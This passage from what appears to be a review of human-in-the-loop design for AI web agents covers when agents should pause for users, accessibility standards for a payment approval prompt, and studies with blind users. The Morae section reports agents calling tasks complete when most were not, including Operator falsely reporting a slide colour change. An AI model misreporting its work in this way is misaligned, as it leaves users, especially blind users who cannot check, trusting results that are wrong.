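score = σ(c − 0.2 × sum of d²) ÷ σ(1)

Here c is 1 if the model asks at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise, and d is how many steps early each false alarm came. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model that never asks has c = 0 and no false alarms, so under the formula it should score σ(0) ÷ σ(1) = 0.5 ÷ 0.731, or about 0.68, far above every model in the paper. The paper reports 0.000 for it, presumably because the researchers' software gives zero for a missed intervention, a rule the formula leaves out. In the published results, trained Gemma scores 0.303, only slightly above an untrained Claude 4 Sonnet at 0.293.

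Huq and colleagues also trained separate versions of LLaVA for the three styles that included interventions. Each group got the best predictions from its own version, except the takeover group, which got better predictions from the hands-on version. The takeover group had provided only 11 intervention steps for training.

A larger sample would help with that, but the model would still learn when people did step in, which can differ from when they should have. Reviewers in the Magentic-UI experiments accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, and a model trained on such people would learn to let the same errors through. A blind user may also seldom take over because she finds a website hard to operate, not because she prefers to leave the work to the agent. An agent that classed her as hands-off would give her fewer chances to step in.

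### Sixteen people rate the result

The researchers put the prediction model into a new extension, PlowPilot, which uses the same agent as CowPilot but prompts the user only when the model predicts that she will intervene. They invited the original 20 participants back, and four came. Twelve newcomers brought the total to 16.

PlowPilot's ratings on six questions with seven-point scales were on average 36.8 percent better than CowPilot's earlier ratings. The abstract describes this as a rise in usefulness, though the questions cover effort, control, preferences and speed. For instance, agreement that the agent made the task faster rose from 4.05 to 5.25.

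People probably did like PlowPilot better, but that may be because it interrupted them less, not because it predicted well. CowPilot had made its users watch every step, so they might have welcomed even a version that stopped less often and at random, which Huq and colleagues didn't test. The newcomers had never used CowPilot, so most of the comparison is between different people. They also had no earlier runs that could reveal their style, so the study is weak evidence for personalised stops in particular. The ratings also don't show how many errors users missed.

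### Whether adaptive stops are predictable

Suppose a PlowPilot user buys museum tickets every month. The agent stops before choosing a time slot in March but not in April, because the model now predicts that she won't step in. If she has come to rely on that stop, she might not be watching when the agent picks the wrong slot.

Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, call an adaptive interface predictable if it follows a strategy users can easily model in their heads. They had 23 people find buttons in a word processor with an extra toolbar whose contents kept changing. The toolbar held the right button either 50 or 70 percent of the time. It showed either the most recently used buttons, a rule people worked out easily, or a random selection.

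Users rated their sense of control at 3.19 on a seven-point scale with the random, 50 percent accurate toolbar. Better accuracy raised the rating to 4.27, predictability to 4.41, and both together to 5.05. Only better accuracy made people faster. Gajos and colleagues conclude that improving one property can't fully make up for losing the other.

On that evidence, an unpredictable agent could still be worth having if it usually stopped in the right places. But the toolbar's mistakes were easy to recover from because every button also stayed in its usual place. An agent could offer the same security by always stopping before payments, keeping a permanent pause button, and using predictions only to add stops. PlowPilot's model caught 8 of 37 interventions in testing, so it isn't accurate enough to justify removing any stops.

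An agent can also place its stops according to its own error rate instead of the user's habits. Zhou and colleagues calculated when a check would save more time than it took, given the chance of an error and the work of redoing later steps. In their test with 48 people, intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54 percent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. Users still had trouble anticipating where checks were needed, and expected few during simple tasks like filling a shopping basket, where agents often failed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems should also require checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

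Asking users whether the stops feel predictable wouldn't show whether they can predict them. In an experiment with 200 people, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, found that explanations changed how predictable a text classifier seemed without making people better at predicting it. Making the classifier more random worsened people's predictions but didn't make it feel less predictable. A proper test of PlowPilot would show people an action and ask whether the agent will stop before it.

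### Editing while the agent works

CowPilot assigns every step to either the person or the agent, but in a shared document both can work at once. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied this with professional designers and an agent that builds web pages in the design program Figma.

Ten designers tried the first version. They could see each element appear and wanted to join in. But the software didn't distinguish their changes from the agent's, so the agent sometimes reversed their edits. Designers whose edits had been reversed avoided intervening again.

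The second version, Cleo, tracks the two sets of changes separately and gives priority to the user's. It revises its plan only when an edit conflicts with the plan or suggests a new direction. Twelve designers used it for two tasks, then watched recordings of themselves and explained their actions. In 33.73 percent of 255 turns, they edited or reused the work while the agent continued. They gave it new spoken instructions in about 27 percent and stopped it in 7 percent.

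A designer's edit could mean several things. Some designers completed a part the agent hadn't reached, which the agent should then skip. Some changed one element to show what they wanted elsewhere, and the agent should repeat that change. Others copied unfinished work to develop separately, and the agent should leave the copy alone. If the agent guesses wrong, it could spread a change the designer wanted in only one place.

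Poor work and misunderstandings prompted many of the interventions, but others had nothing to do with errors. In 14.5 percent of turns, designers wanted to see or use part of the result sooner, and in 4.3 percent the unfinished page gave them a new idea. More capable agents would therefore reduce interventions but not end them. The designers were experienced and Cleo was built to encourage joint work, so the one-third figure is weak evidence of how often other people would intervene.

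Cleo's spoken instructions could help someone who can't use a mouse, but Cleo shows its progress on a visual canvas, where a floating character marks the agent's position. To edit safely alongside the agent, a screen reader user would need to hear which element it was changing.

Stepping in also helps only if the agent adjusts. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web agents partway through 165 tasks with a message that added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. After an added requirement, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55 percent of tasks. Some of the failures were due to the difficulty of the tasks, and newer models would probably do better. Most of the agents' successes came within about ten actions of the message, so a user who sees no progress by then has good reason to pause the agent. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests coding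 agents on a harder case, in which a simulated user makes a conflicting edit to the code itself.

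## Usability and accessibility standards applied to a payment approval

An agent that always stops before a payment still needs a prompt that people can read and answer. Designers can check that prompt against published standards before they recruit users to test it.

Suppose the agent has chosen two museum tickets and opens a pop-up on its own web page. The pop-up reads "Confirm payment: £44.00". A dot beside the price is green if the museum gives refunds and red if it doesn't. A tick and a cross sit underneath, four pixels apart. Each is 16 pixels square and responds only to a click or tap. After 60 seconds the pop-up vanishes and the agent abandons the purchase. Until then, a log of the agent's work keeps scrolling beside the pop-up, because the agent compares other slots while it waits.

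This hypothetical design is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, because the agent can't pay anything until the user clicks. Someone with good eyesight and a mouse could answer it in a few seconds.

### ISO's interaction principles

ISO 9241-110, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), sets out seven principles for how people and interactive systems should work together. A system should suit the user's tasks, explain itself (self-descriptiveness), behave as people expect, be easy to learn, leave the user in control (controllability), cope with mistakes (use error robustness) and encourage people to keep using it (user engagement). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed the standard in 2025. It applies to all interactive systems but doesn't cover the specifics of AI features, so a designer has to work out what each principle means for an agent.

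A self-descriptive interface presents the information users need, where they need it, to make it obvious what the system can do and how to use it. The pop-up gives the price but not the date, the time or the number of tickets. It also doesn't explain the dot, or what happens when the minute is up. A better prompt would read: "Pay £44.00 for 2 tickets, Saturday 12 December, 2.30 pm. The museum does not give refunds." Its buttons would be "Pay £44.00", "Change the order" and "Don't buy".

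Controllability includes control over the speed and sequence of the interaction. The user can't control the speed because of the timer, and can't control the sequence because the choice between tick and cross doesn't let them go back to the time slots and then return to the payment.

An interface has use error robustness when it helps users avoid errors, tolerates the errors they make and helps them recover. ISO defines a use error as an action, "or lack of user action", whose result differs from what the manufacturer intended or the user expected. It prefers this term to "user error" because it doesn't imply that the user is to blame. A blind user who loses the tickets because she never hears about the pop-up has made a use error by doing nothing. If the designer reversed the default, so that the agent paid when nobody answered, doing nothing would cost her £44.

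ISO's definition of use error is harder to apply to an agent's own mistakes because it excludes malfunctions, and it is unclear whether an agent that picks the wrong Saturday has malfunctioned or only guessed badly. A user who approves the wrong Saturday has made a use error in either case, so the prompt should help the user notice the date.

ISO accepts that designers sometimes have to trade one principle against another. Its example is a smartwatch, whose screen is too small to explain everything, so the designer relies more on familiar conventions. This could be a bad trade for a payment, because users might press a familiar tick without knowing what they are paying for. It might be better for the watch to announce the request and for the user to decide on their phone. User engagement, which ISO describes as presenting functions in "an inviting and motivating manner", deserves little weight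 here because a payment prompt shouldn't make paying more inviting than refusing.

Part 20 of the same series, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2021), warns that violating any of the principles will limit accessibility. For example, when the prompt omits the refund terms, a sighted user can glance at the museum's page in the live browser view, but a screen-reader user would have to leave the prompt, find the terms and get back within the minute.

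### Eight WCAG criteria

Unlike the ISO principles, WCAG has a pass mark. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) assigns each WCAG criterion to Level A, AA or AAA. A page conforms at Level AA if it meets every applicable criterion at Levels A and AA.

According to W3C's *What's New in WCAG 2.2*, WCAG 2.2 became a web standard in October 2023 and added nine criteria to version 2.1. ISO/IEC reissued it as an international standard in 2025 (*Information technology*). The payment approval pop-up has at least eight faults under WCAG 2.2.

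| Criterion | Level | In WCAG since | Fault in the pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4.1 Use of Color | A | 2.0 | Only the dot's colour shows whether the museum gives refunds |
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | A | 2.0 | The tick and cross need a mouse or touchscreen |
| 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable | A | 2.0 | The user can't change or extend the 60 seconds |
| 2.2.2 Pause, Stop, Hide | A | 2.0 | The user can't stop the log from scrolling |
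| 2.4.11 Focus Not Obscured (Minimum) | AA | 2.2 | The pop-up can cover the control a keyboard user has reached |
| 2.5.8 Target Size (Minimum) | AA | 2.2 | The tick and cross are too small and too close together |
| 3.3.4 Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data) | AA | 2.0 | The user can't review or correct the order |
| 4.1.3 Status Messages | AA | 2.1 | A screen reader doesn't announce the pop-up |

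### Reaching and pressing the buttons

W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2021), a draft of the current version, requires every function to be "operable through a keyboard interface" (criterion 2.1.1). Speech input, sip-and-puff devices and single switches often work through the same interface, so an approval tick that works only with a mouse shuts out their users too. An ordinary button is an easy fix, because browsers make it work from the keyboard automatically.

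A keyboard user also needs to see which control has focus, meaning the one that will respond to her next key press. She moves focus with the Tab key. Criterion 2.4.7 (Level AA) requires a visible focus indicator, such as an outline. The newer 2.4.11 requires that the control with focus be "not entirely hidden due to author-created content". If the pop-up covers the page's "Stop agent" button, she can tab to that button without seeing it. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.4.11 Focus Not Obscured (Minimum) (Level AA)* notes that people in this position may think the system has stopped responding.

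The best repair is a modal dialog, a window that takes focus when it opens and keeps it until the user dismisses the window. W3C says that a properly constructed modal dialog always meets success criterion 2.4.11. Screen readers also announce the dialog, because they announce whatever takes focus.

A modal dialog creates two new risks when an agent uses it to request approval. If the user is typing a message when the dialog opens with focus on "Pay £44.00", her next press of the space bar could buy the tickets. Focus should start on the text of the request, where pressing a key does nothing. The dialog also blocks the museum's page and the log, which she might want to check, so it needs to include the relevant details or a button that sets the request aside without cancelling it.

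Criterion 2.5.8 requires targets of "at least 24 by 24 CSS pixels". A CSS pixel is a browser's unit of length, nominally 1/96 of an inch, so 24 of them make about 6 millimetres. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.8* describes an exception for small targets with enough space around them. The tester draws a circle 24 pixels across around the centre of each target, and the circles must not overlap. In the pop-up:

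distance between centres = 8 + 4 + 8 = 20 pixels

The circles overlap by four pixels, so the design fails. Widening the gap from four pixels to eight would be enough to pass, but someone with a tremor could still hit the tick when she meant the cross. Full-sized, text-labelled buttons would meet the criterion easily and show her what she is pressing.

### The 60-second limit

W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* counts the closing of a window for answering a request as a time limit. The pop-up could meet the criterion in any of these ways:

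- The user can turn the limit off before she encounters it.
- She can adjust it beforehand to at least ten times the default, which here is ten minutes.
- The agent warns her before time runs out and gives her at least 20 seconds to extend the limit with a simple action, at least ten times.

W3C bases these numbers on clinical experience and other guidelines. If users normally have 15 seconds to press a switch, raising the limit to 150 seconds would be enough for almost everyone, including people who have trouble pressing it. W3C lists the options from most to least helpful, and extending the time limit comes last. In a payment prompt, repeated extensions could be quite disruptive, since a warning every minute would interrupt a user who is still listening to the order details. Turning the limit off at set-up avoids this.

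There may be a second time limit, because many ticket sites hold seats for only a short time. W3C gives two examples with a two-minute hold. On one site, tickets can sell out quickly, so W3C treats the limit as essential and exempts it. The other site lets buyers extend the hold. The exemption doesn't cover the agent's 60-second limit, because a request for permission works just as well if the user takes five minutes to answer. The agent's designer doesn't control the museum's hold, so the criterion doesn't make her responsible for it, but the user still loses the seats if it expires.

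The site in W3C's first example reduces the time pressure by collecting names and payment details before the clock starts. An agent could go further and ask for approval before it reserves anything. The user could take as long as she liked to approve two tickets for Saturday at 2.30 pm at no more than £44, and the agent would then reserve and pay within seconds. If the price or slot had changed, the agent would have to ask again. She might lose the slot while deciding, but she wouldn't have a time limit.

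Leaving a payment request open indefinitely creates a security risk. W3C points out that people walk away from terminals used for financial transactions without signing off, so the next person can use them. One solution is to keep the request in the task list for a day and require a fingerprint or password to pay. The one-day limit is exempt from W3C's criterion on time limits, which doesn't apply to limits longer than 20 hours because they outlast a full waking day.

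### Colour and the moving log

Under criterion 1.4.1, colour must not be "the only visual means of conveying information". Someone who can't tell red from green can't tell a red warning dot from a green one. Writing "High risk" beside the dot would meet the criterion, but users still wouldn't know what the risk was. "The museum does not give refunds" also meets it and states the risk, which helps the user decide. Screen readers need text, so this sentence also helps people who can't see the dot.

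The log distracts some people from the decision. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.2 Pause, Stop, Hide (Level A)* requires "a mechanism for the user to pause, stop, or hide" information that starts moving automatically, lasts more than five seconds and appears alongside other content, unless the movement is essential. W3C says continuous movement can make it hard for people with attention deficits to concentrate on the rest of the page. Moving text can also cause problems for screen readers.

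The log seems to count as starting automatically even though the user started the agent, because she asked for tickets and the scrolling text beside her payment decision is a side effect. A supplier might argue otherwise, with some support from W3C's explanation, which excludes movement that results directly from pressing a button.

A button marked "Pause" would satisfy the criterion, but it could badly mislead her into thinking she had paused the agent when she had only frozen the log. The page needs separate buttons for "Pause log" and "Pause agent", or the agent could stop working while it waits for an answer, which would also stop the log.

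W3C doesn't require software to keep information that arrives during a pause. That makes sense for a stock ticker, where old prices would mislead users. But an agent's log should keep everything and resume where the user stopped reading, because the missing lines might show that the agent switched to a different date.

### An order the user can correct

W3C's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* (2008), criterion 3.3.4, requires at least one of three safeguards on pages that cause financial transactions or legal commitments. The submission is reversible, the page checks the user's data for input errors and lets her correct them, or the page provides a way of "reviewing, confirming, and correcting information before finalizing the submission".

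W3C wrote this criterion for people who fill in forms themselves. Suppose a museum's checkout meets it with a review page that lists the tickets, the date and the total. An agent reads that page and clicks through it, and the user sees only "Confirm payment: £44.00", so they can't check the tickets or the date before they pay.

Checking for input errors helps even less. The museum's form can reject 31 November, but it will accept the wrong Saturday, which is a valid date. The agent's typical mistakes are also valid entries that don't match what the user wanted.

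For the user's sake, the agent's dialog should therefore repeat the contents of the museum's review page and let her correct them. "Change the order" could let her edit the date, time and number of tickets. AgentClick lets users edit emails and plans in a similar way. If the museum allowed refunds for a day and the user could find the refund button, a simpler prompt could meet the criterion because the purchase would be reversible.

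### The other stages

The same criteria apply before and after the payment. At the plan stage, if users can reorder the steps by dragging, they also need a way to do so with the keyboard. Plover lets users draw on screenshots, and criterion 2.1.1 exempts functions that depend on the path of a movement, such as freehand drawing. The exemption shouldn't cover circling a field, because the circle only identifies a place on the screen, which a user could also pick from a list.

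Approving a plan usually isn't a financial transaction, so SC 3.3.4 doesn't apply. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.6 Error Prevention (All) (Level AAA)* extends the same safeguards to any page that requires the user to submit information. An editable plan would meet that standard, though designers aiming for Level AA don't have to meet it.

CowPilot's five-second countdown during execution is harder to fix than the payment pop-up. It is too short for a 20-second warning, so the designer has to let users turn it off or set it to at least 50 seconds beforehand. At 50 seconds per action, a 20-step task could involve almost 17 minutes of waiting. Letting users approve each step when they are ready would probably be less tedious.

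At the result stage, an agent often shows that it has finished by removing the word "Working" or a spinning symbol. A sighted user notices this, but a screen-reader user may hear nothing and keep waiting. W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* recommends a message such as "system available" in cases like this, hidden from view if necessary. For the tickets, "Paid £44.00. The museum has emailed your tickets" would be more useful.

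### How much to announce

It is harder to decide how much of an agent's work a screen reader should announce. Criterion 4.1.3 requires that assistive technologies can present status messages "without receiving focus", so that the user isn't moved away from what she is doing. A status message reports the result of an action, the progress of a process, an error or the waiting state of an application. The original pop-up arguably reports a waiting state, so a screen reader should be able to announce it. Once the designer turns it into a modal dialog, W3C no longer counts it as a status message, because the change of focus already alerts the user.

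The log is harder to make accessible. Designers can give it a "log" role, a label in the page's code that lets screen readers announce new lines as they arrive. Suppose the agent adds a line every three seconds and each line takes five seconds to hear. After one minute, it has added 20 lines, or 100 seconds of speech. If the screen reader plays them all in order, the user is 40 seconds behind and can hardly read anything else while they play.

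W3C warns against making an application too "chatty" and recommends user testing to find the right level of feedback. The criterion requires designers to make the messages they display available to assistive technology, but not to create new ones. Screen readers can also delay or suppress less important messages if the user prefers.

Too few announcements also cause problems. A sighted user can notice that the agent has opened an unfamiliar website even while she works on something else. Someone who hears only "Finished" can't step in before that point. An agent could announce every request for a decision, every failure and the end of the task, and keep the other steps in a log. A keyboard command that reads out the latest step would let the user check progress at any time. Some users will want every step announced during an unfamiliar purchase and almost none the tenth time, so the level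 of detail should be easy to change partway through. The criterion doesn't specify a default level, so studies with blind users should establish one.

### Cognitive and learning disabilities

WCAG covers some disabilities better than others. W3C says in the abstract for version 2.2 that the guidelines provide only some accommodation for learning disabilities and cognitive limitations, and "will not address every user need". W3C therefore publishes separate guidance on making content usable for people with cognitive and learning disabilities. Its recommendations include clear language, help with avoiding and correcting mistakes, and processes that don't rely on memory. The guidance is advisory, so a page can conform to WCAG without following it.

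Remembering the request is a particular problem with agents, because the user may have made it half an hour earlier and been doing something else since. The repaired dialog could start with "You asked for Saturday afternoon, the cheapest slot after 1 pm" and then give the agent's choice, so that she can compare the two without recalling her own words.

"You can't get your money back" is easier for many people to understand than "non-refundable". The dialog could also show what happens next, for example "If you press Pay, the museum will charge your card now". Keeping the request open would let the user ask a friend or support worker before she answers, which is hard to do in 60 seconds.

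More explanation isn't always better, though. Someone who reads slowly may find a complete record of the agent's search as unhelpful as the price alone. A short approval request with the details one click away seems the most promising, but any fact that would change most people's answer, such as the refund terms, must be on the first screen.

### Deliberate friction

Designers sometimes add friction by deliberately making an action slower or harder, so that people think before taking it. Friction is easier to justify for payments than for most actions. Approval fatigue can set in over a long session, as it did for Anthropic's paid testers, and a tick that takes a fraction of a second to press does nothing to prevent it.

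ISO lists "additional unnecessary steps not required as part of the task" among the usability problems that its principles help prevent. Whether a check is unnecessary depends on the task. A second screen is an unnecessary step if the task is to pay, but if the task is to buy the right tickets, looking at the date is part of it.

Friction doesn't slow everyone equally. Suppose the dialog makes the user type the amount before she can pay. A fast typist enters "44" in a second and may not think about it. Someone who enters text with a single switch might need 15 seconds for each press. Typing both digits and pressing Enter would then take 45 seconds, even at an optimistic one press per character. People with dyslexia or difficulty with numbers may mistype a price they understood.

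Holding a button down for three seconds is also awkward for people with tremors or weak hands, and WCAG 2.1.1 rules out functions that require specific timings for individual keystrokes. A delay before the "Pay" button starts to work causes less trouble, since a screen-reader user will usually still be listening to the order. But if she reaches the button early and hears that it is unavailable, she may think the payment has failed.

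Letting disabled users skip the check isn't enough either. Under the principle of equitable use in ISO's Part 20, the means of use should be "identical whenever possible; equivalent when not", and accessible versions shouldn't put people's safety or security at greater risk. If everyone else has to confirm the date and a blind user can pay with one key press, the blind user has less protection against the agent's mistakes.

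Directing people's attention is probably better than making the button harder to press. The dialog could put the date before the "Pay" button in reading order and state any difference from the original request, such as "You asked for Saturday. Only Sunday is available." This adds a few seconds for a screen-reader user and no extra presses for a switch user. It could also save everyone from confirming details that haven't changed.

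This is a design judgment that an experiment could prove wrong. The experiment would have to compare how many wrong orders people approve in each version and how many correct orders they fail to complete, with separate results for each input method. A version that halved wrong approvals could still be a poor choice if most people who use switch devices gave up.

### EN 301 549

EN 301 549, the European accessibility standard for information technology, covers software and documents as well as websites, so it can apply to an agent that runs in a desktop app or a terminal. According to Sitebrunch, version 4.1.1 came out in September 2026 and builds on WCAG 2.2. The EU's Official Journal has not yet cited that version. It still cites version 3.2.1, which builds on WCAG 2.1, and this citation matters for the laws that refer to the standard.

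For the payment pop-up, the two versions differ by two repairs. The criteria on hidden focus and target size are new in WCAG 2.2, so a supplier working only to version 3.2.1 could let the pop-up cover the "Stop agent" button and leave the tiny tick and cross as they are. The other six faults count under both versions. Both repairs are easy to make while designing the dialog, so there is little reason to wait for the citation.

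### What passing the tests leaves open

Checking conformance is difficult. In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that each test a page against one WCAG criterion by operating its controls. They compared the agents' findings with expert audits of 24 pages from 11 scholarly platforms. The agents found 67 of the 78 problems in the audits (86 percent), while axe-core, a widely used rule-based checker, found 36 percent. The agents also found nine of ten keyboard problems that both axe-core and a model without interactive tools missed.

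However, the agents produced more doubtful findings. Only 56 percent of their findings matched the experts' audits, compared with 90 percent for axe-core. That implies the agents reported about 120 problems, about 53 of which the experts hadn't reported. Some of those 53 may be real, because Mishra and colleagues treated any problem missing from the audits as absent.

The tests used saved copies of pages, which could easily lack an approval prompt. The prompt appears only after the agent has reached the checkout, and in this example it lasts a minute. A tester has to run the agent up to the payment with a dummy card, then answer the prompt by keyboard and with a screen reader.

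Even a perfect audit would measure barriers, not comprehension. Mishra and colleagues, citing research with blind web users, note that a checklist doesn't cover every problem people encounter. Suppose the repaired dialog meets all eight criteria, but the agent has chosen Saturday 19 December instead of the 12th. A user can reach the button, hear the date clearly, take as long as she likes and still approve the wrong date. An audit against WCAG would give the same result if she had checked the date and wanted the 19th.

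Researchers could test whether people understand the decision by planting errors like this one in some of the orders. Before pressing anything, each participant would say in her own words what the agent is about to buy, when the visit is and whether she could get a refund. The researchers would then count the wrong orders she approved and the correct ones she refused.

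## Morae and OLLA, agents tested with blind users

Researchers have to study blind people using an agent to find out whether they know what it has done for them, because an accessibility audit can establish that a screen reader reaches every button but not what the user understands. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) began with two totally blind and two legally blind people, none of whom had used an agent before. The four used an ordinary browser agent for a week on their own shopping, travel booking and documents.

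They made 638 requests, 576 of which were for tasks the websites allowed. The agent reported completing 484 of these, but two annotators who checked the screenshots and logs disagreed with its reports.

| What had happened in the 484 "complete" tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent had done the task correctly | 189 |
| The agent had made a clear mistake | 113 |
| The request left out details, and the agent left fields empty or on their defaults | 107 |
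| Several options fitted the request, and the agent picked one | 75 |

So only 39 percent of the tasks reported as "complete" were actually complete. The 182 tasks in the last two rows aren't mistakes in quite the same sense. Someone who books a flight without naming a class may be happy with economy, but she didn't choose it and usually didn't know she had a choice. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent took one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours or the better-rated options.

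Follow-up interviews showed that participants had been unaware of the alternatives in 95 percent of the situations discussed. It is unclear how many situations that figure is based on, because the paper describes interviews about three such tasks per person, and no whole number out of 12 comes to 95 percent. Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion.

The participants still liked the agent. In the interviews, they completed 40 percent of tasks with it and 25 percent with a screen reader alone. They took about 42 seconds per task with the agent and 217 with the screen reader.

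*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) found that blind users often blame themselves when an AI system fails. For example, a person who gets the wrong flight might think she phrased the request badly, when the agent never let her choose.

### What a sighted user gets by watching

Agents point, click and type much as sighted people do, so a sighted person can follow an agent and take over. For *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday computer tasks. The sighted group mostly used the mouse, while the blind and low-vision group worked from the keyboard.

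Sighted users pick up a lot from the screen without trying, but the agent has to put that information into words for screen reader users.

| What a sighted user sees | What the agent has to state |
|---|---|
| Several drinks side by side at the same price | That there is a choice, and how the drinks differ |
| The pointer moving to a button | Which button the agent is about to press |
| A page that has stopped changing | Whether the agent is working, waiting for her or stuck |
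| The number beside the cart going from 0 to 1 | That the item is in the cart, and which item it is |
| A slide turning blue | The colour that the slide now has |

The last row comes from a real failure shown by Peng and colleagues, in which OpenAI's Operator reported that it had made a slide's background purple when the slide was light blue. A sighted user would notice the error, but a blind user would hear that the task was finished and might present the blue slide to her colleagues.

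One possible remedy is to make the agent work the way its user does, so that she can follow it with her own screen reader. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tested something close to this with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It completed 78.3 percent of the tasks normally, 41.7 percent when limited to the keyboard, and 28.3 percent when limited to a magnified part of the screen. Even the keyboard version didn't really work the way a blind person does, because it relied on screenshots and couldn't use the screen reader's output.

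It also tended to stop one step early, for instance before pressing "Save". The blind participants listened for a confirmation such as "Saved" before they considered a task done. These restrictions would probably hinder newer models less. For now, it seems better to let the agent work in its own way and have it describe what it is doing.

### How Morae decides when to pause

Peng and colleagues built Morae by extending the browser agent from the field study. Morae runs on GPT-4o and stops when the user's preference is unclear.

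Before each step, the model considers the request, the current page and what the agent has done so far. It plans its next actions and marks some as critical, meaning that they carry out something the user asked for or uncover information she would need in order to choose. It then writes questions for itself, such as whether several items fit the request or whether the user left out a date. It can answer yes, answer no, or decide that a question is unanswerable or unimportant and move on. The results give two values:

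A = 1 if any answer is yes, meaning that a choice is open, and 0 otherwise

I = 1 if the agent has recorded enough detail for the user to make an informed choice, and 0 otherwise

The decision function combines these values with the plan. The right-hand column shows the function applied to the request "add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to my cart".

| Situation | What Morae does | With the sparkling water |
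|---|---|---|
| A critical action is outstanding | Carries it out | Searches the shop and sorts the results by price |
| A = 1 and I = 0 | Gathers more details | Finds several flavours at the lowest price and looks up their ratings |
| A = 1 and I = 1 | Pauses and asks | Presents the flavours and ratings, then waits |
| A = 0 | Continues with the plan | Adds the flavour the user chose |

The order matters. If Morae asked about flavours before sorting by price, the user might choose carefully among drinks that weren't the cheapest.

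The method works only if the model detects that there is something to ask the user. If it misses the other flavours, every answer is no and Morae continues without asking. Waypoint's labels for assumptions have the same limitation.

The function also responds to unclear choices, not to dangerous actions. If "Delete my 2023 tax folder" is clear, A = 0 and Morae would go ahead. Consequential actions therefore need a separate permission prompt. The agent in the field study had instructions to ask for confirmation before purchases, deletions and messages. Peng and colleagues suggest replacing Morae's yes-or-no decision with a score for each step, so that a payment would trigger a pause more readily than scrolling.

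### Forms and sounds

When Morae pauses, it creates a form for the open choices. If a user asks for the fastest flight between two cities but gives no date, ticket type or class, the form lists the missing details and the current defaults. It has radio buttons for picking one option and text fields for typing an answer. Each decision has its own heading, so she can jump between them with her screen reader. She can also ignore the form and type a reply.

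With the form, she doesn't have to remember every field. One participant in the field study had said he lost track of what a page required when it had many fields.

Morae plays a click when it presses a button and a typing sound when it enters text. It plays one tone when it needs an answer from the user and another when an action succeeds. After a task, users can have a second model check the result visually. They can also ask how to do the task themselves, and Morae answers with shortcuts for their screen reader.

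Sounds are quick, but a click doesn't tell a blind user which button the agent pressed. *Sidekick* (2026) describes an agent that plays similar sounds and also speaks, for instance to say that it has typed 65 in cell D7 and will now press Enter. This audio can interfere with the screen reader. In a study of non-visual diagrams, *QUARTZ* (2026) reports that sounds sometimes played over one participant's screen reader and made both hard to follow.

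*Coral* (2026) separates the two more carefully. When something important changes on the screen, a sound signals that a description is coming, without interrupting what the user is listening to. Her own screen reader then speaks a one-sentence summary. If she cuts it off by pressing a key, she can replay it with a shortcut. The shortcut replays only the latest summary, so a user whose agent makes three changes in a row would still need a log to recover the first two.

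### A test of 256 tasks

Peng and colleagues compared Morae with Operator and three simpler designs on tasks from the field study. In 128 tasks the request left a choice open, and an agent succeeded only if it paused at exactly the step the researchers had marked. In the other 128, the agent had to finish without pausing. Each agent tried each task three times.

| Agent | Success where a pause was needed | Success where none was needed | Overall success | Share of pauses that were correct |
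|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to pause when a preference is unclear | 18.0% | 33.1% | 25.5% | 60.0% |
| Asks itself questions at the first step only | 32.3% | 25.0% | 28.6% | 30.2% |
| Asks itself questions at every step | 41.1% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 32.6% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 55.2% | 59.7% |

A model that was only told to pause when unsure rarely paused. Asking questions at every step made it pause far more often, but usually at the wrong time. Morae's planning stage, which puts critical actions first, seems to have made the biggest difference.

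Morae beat Operator clearly where the user had a choice to make and lost clearly where she didn't. The published rates imply that Morae stopped needlessly in about 49 of the 128 clear tasks, and Operator in about 28. Which agent does better overall therefore depends on how often requests leave something open. Morae gains 14.8 percentage points on open requests and loses 10.7 on clear ones, so the two agents are level when the share of open requests, p, satisfies:

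14.8 × p = 10.7 × (1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.42

The test used equal numbers of both kinds, which puts Morae slightly ahead. A practised user who gives complete instructions might do better with Operator.

Success rates count needless and missed pauses equally, even though a needless pause takes a few seconds and a missed one can put the wrong product in the cart without the user knowing. This difference favours Morae for a blind user. But about four in ten of its pauses were mistaken, which could cause something like approval fatigue.

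The test also slightly favored Morae, because the researchers had designed its pausing rules using other requests from the same four people. Both agents are now old, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

### Ten people compare three agents

Ten other blind or legally blind people, aged 28 to 55, tried Morae, Operator and the original browser agent. Their tasks included putting the highest-rated beer in a shopping cart, changing a calendar event and adding page numbers to a document.

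| Average | Original agent | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.92 | 2.98 | 4.03 |
| Completion time | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Awareness of what the agent was doing (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Awareness of results (1 to 7) | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Confidence in using the agent independently (1 to 7) | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

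All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it was the slowest. Peng and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to its questions. People's choices also varied more with Morae, as one would expect when shoppers pick the beer themselves.

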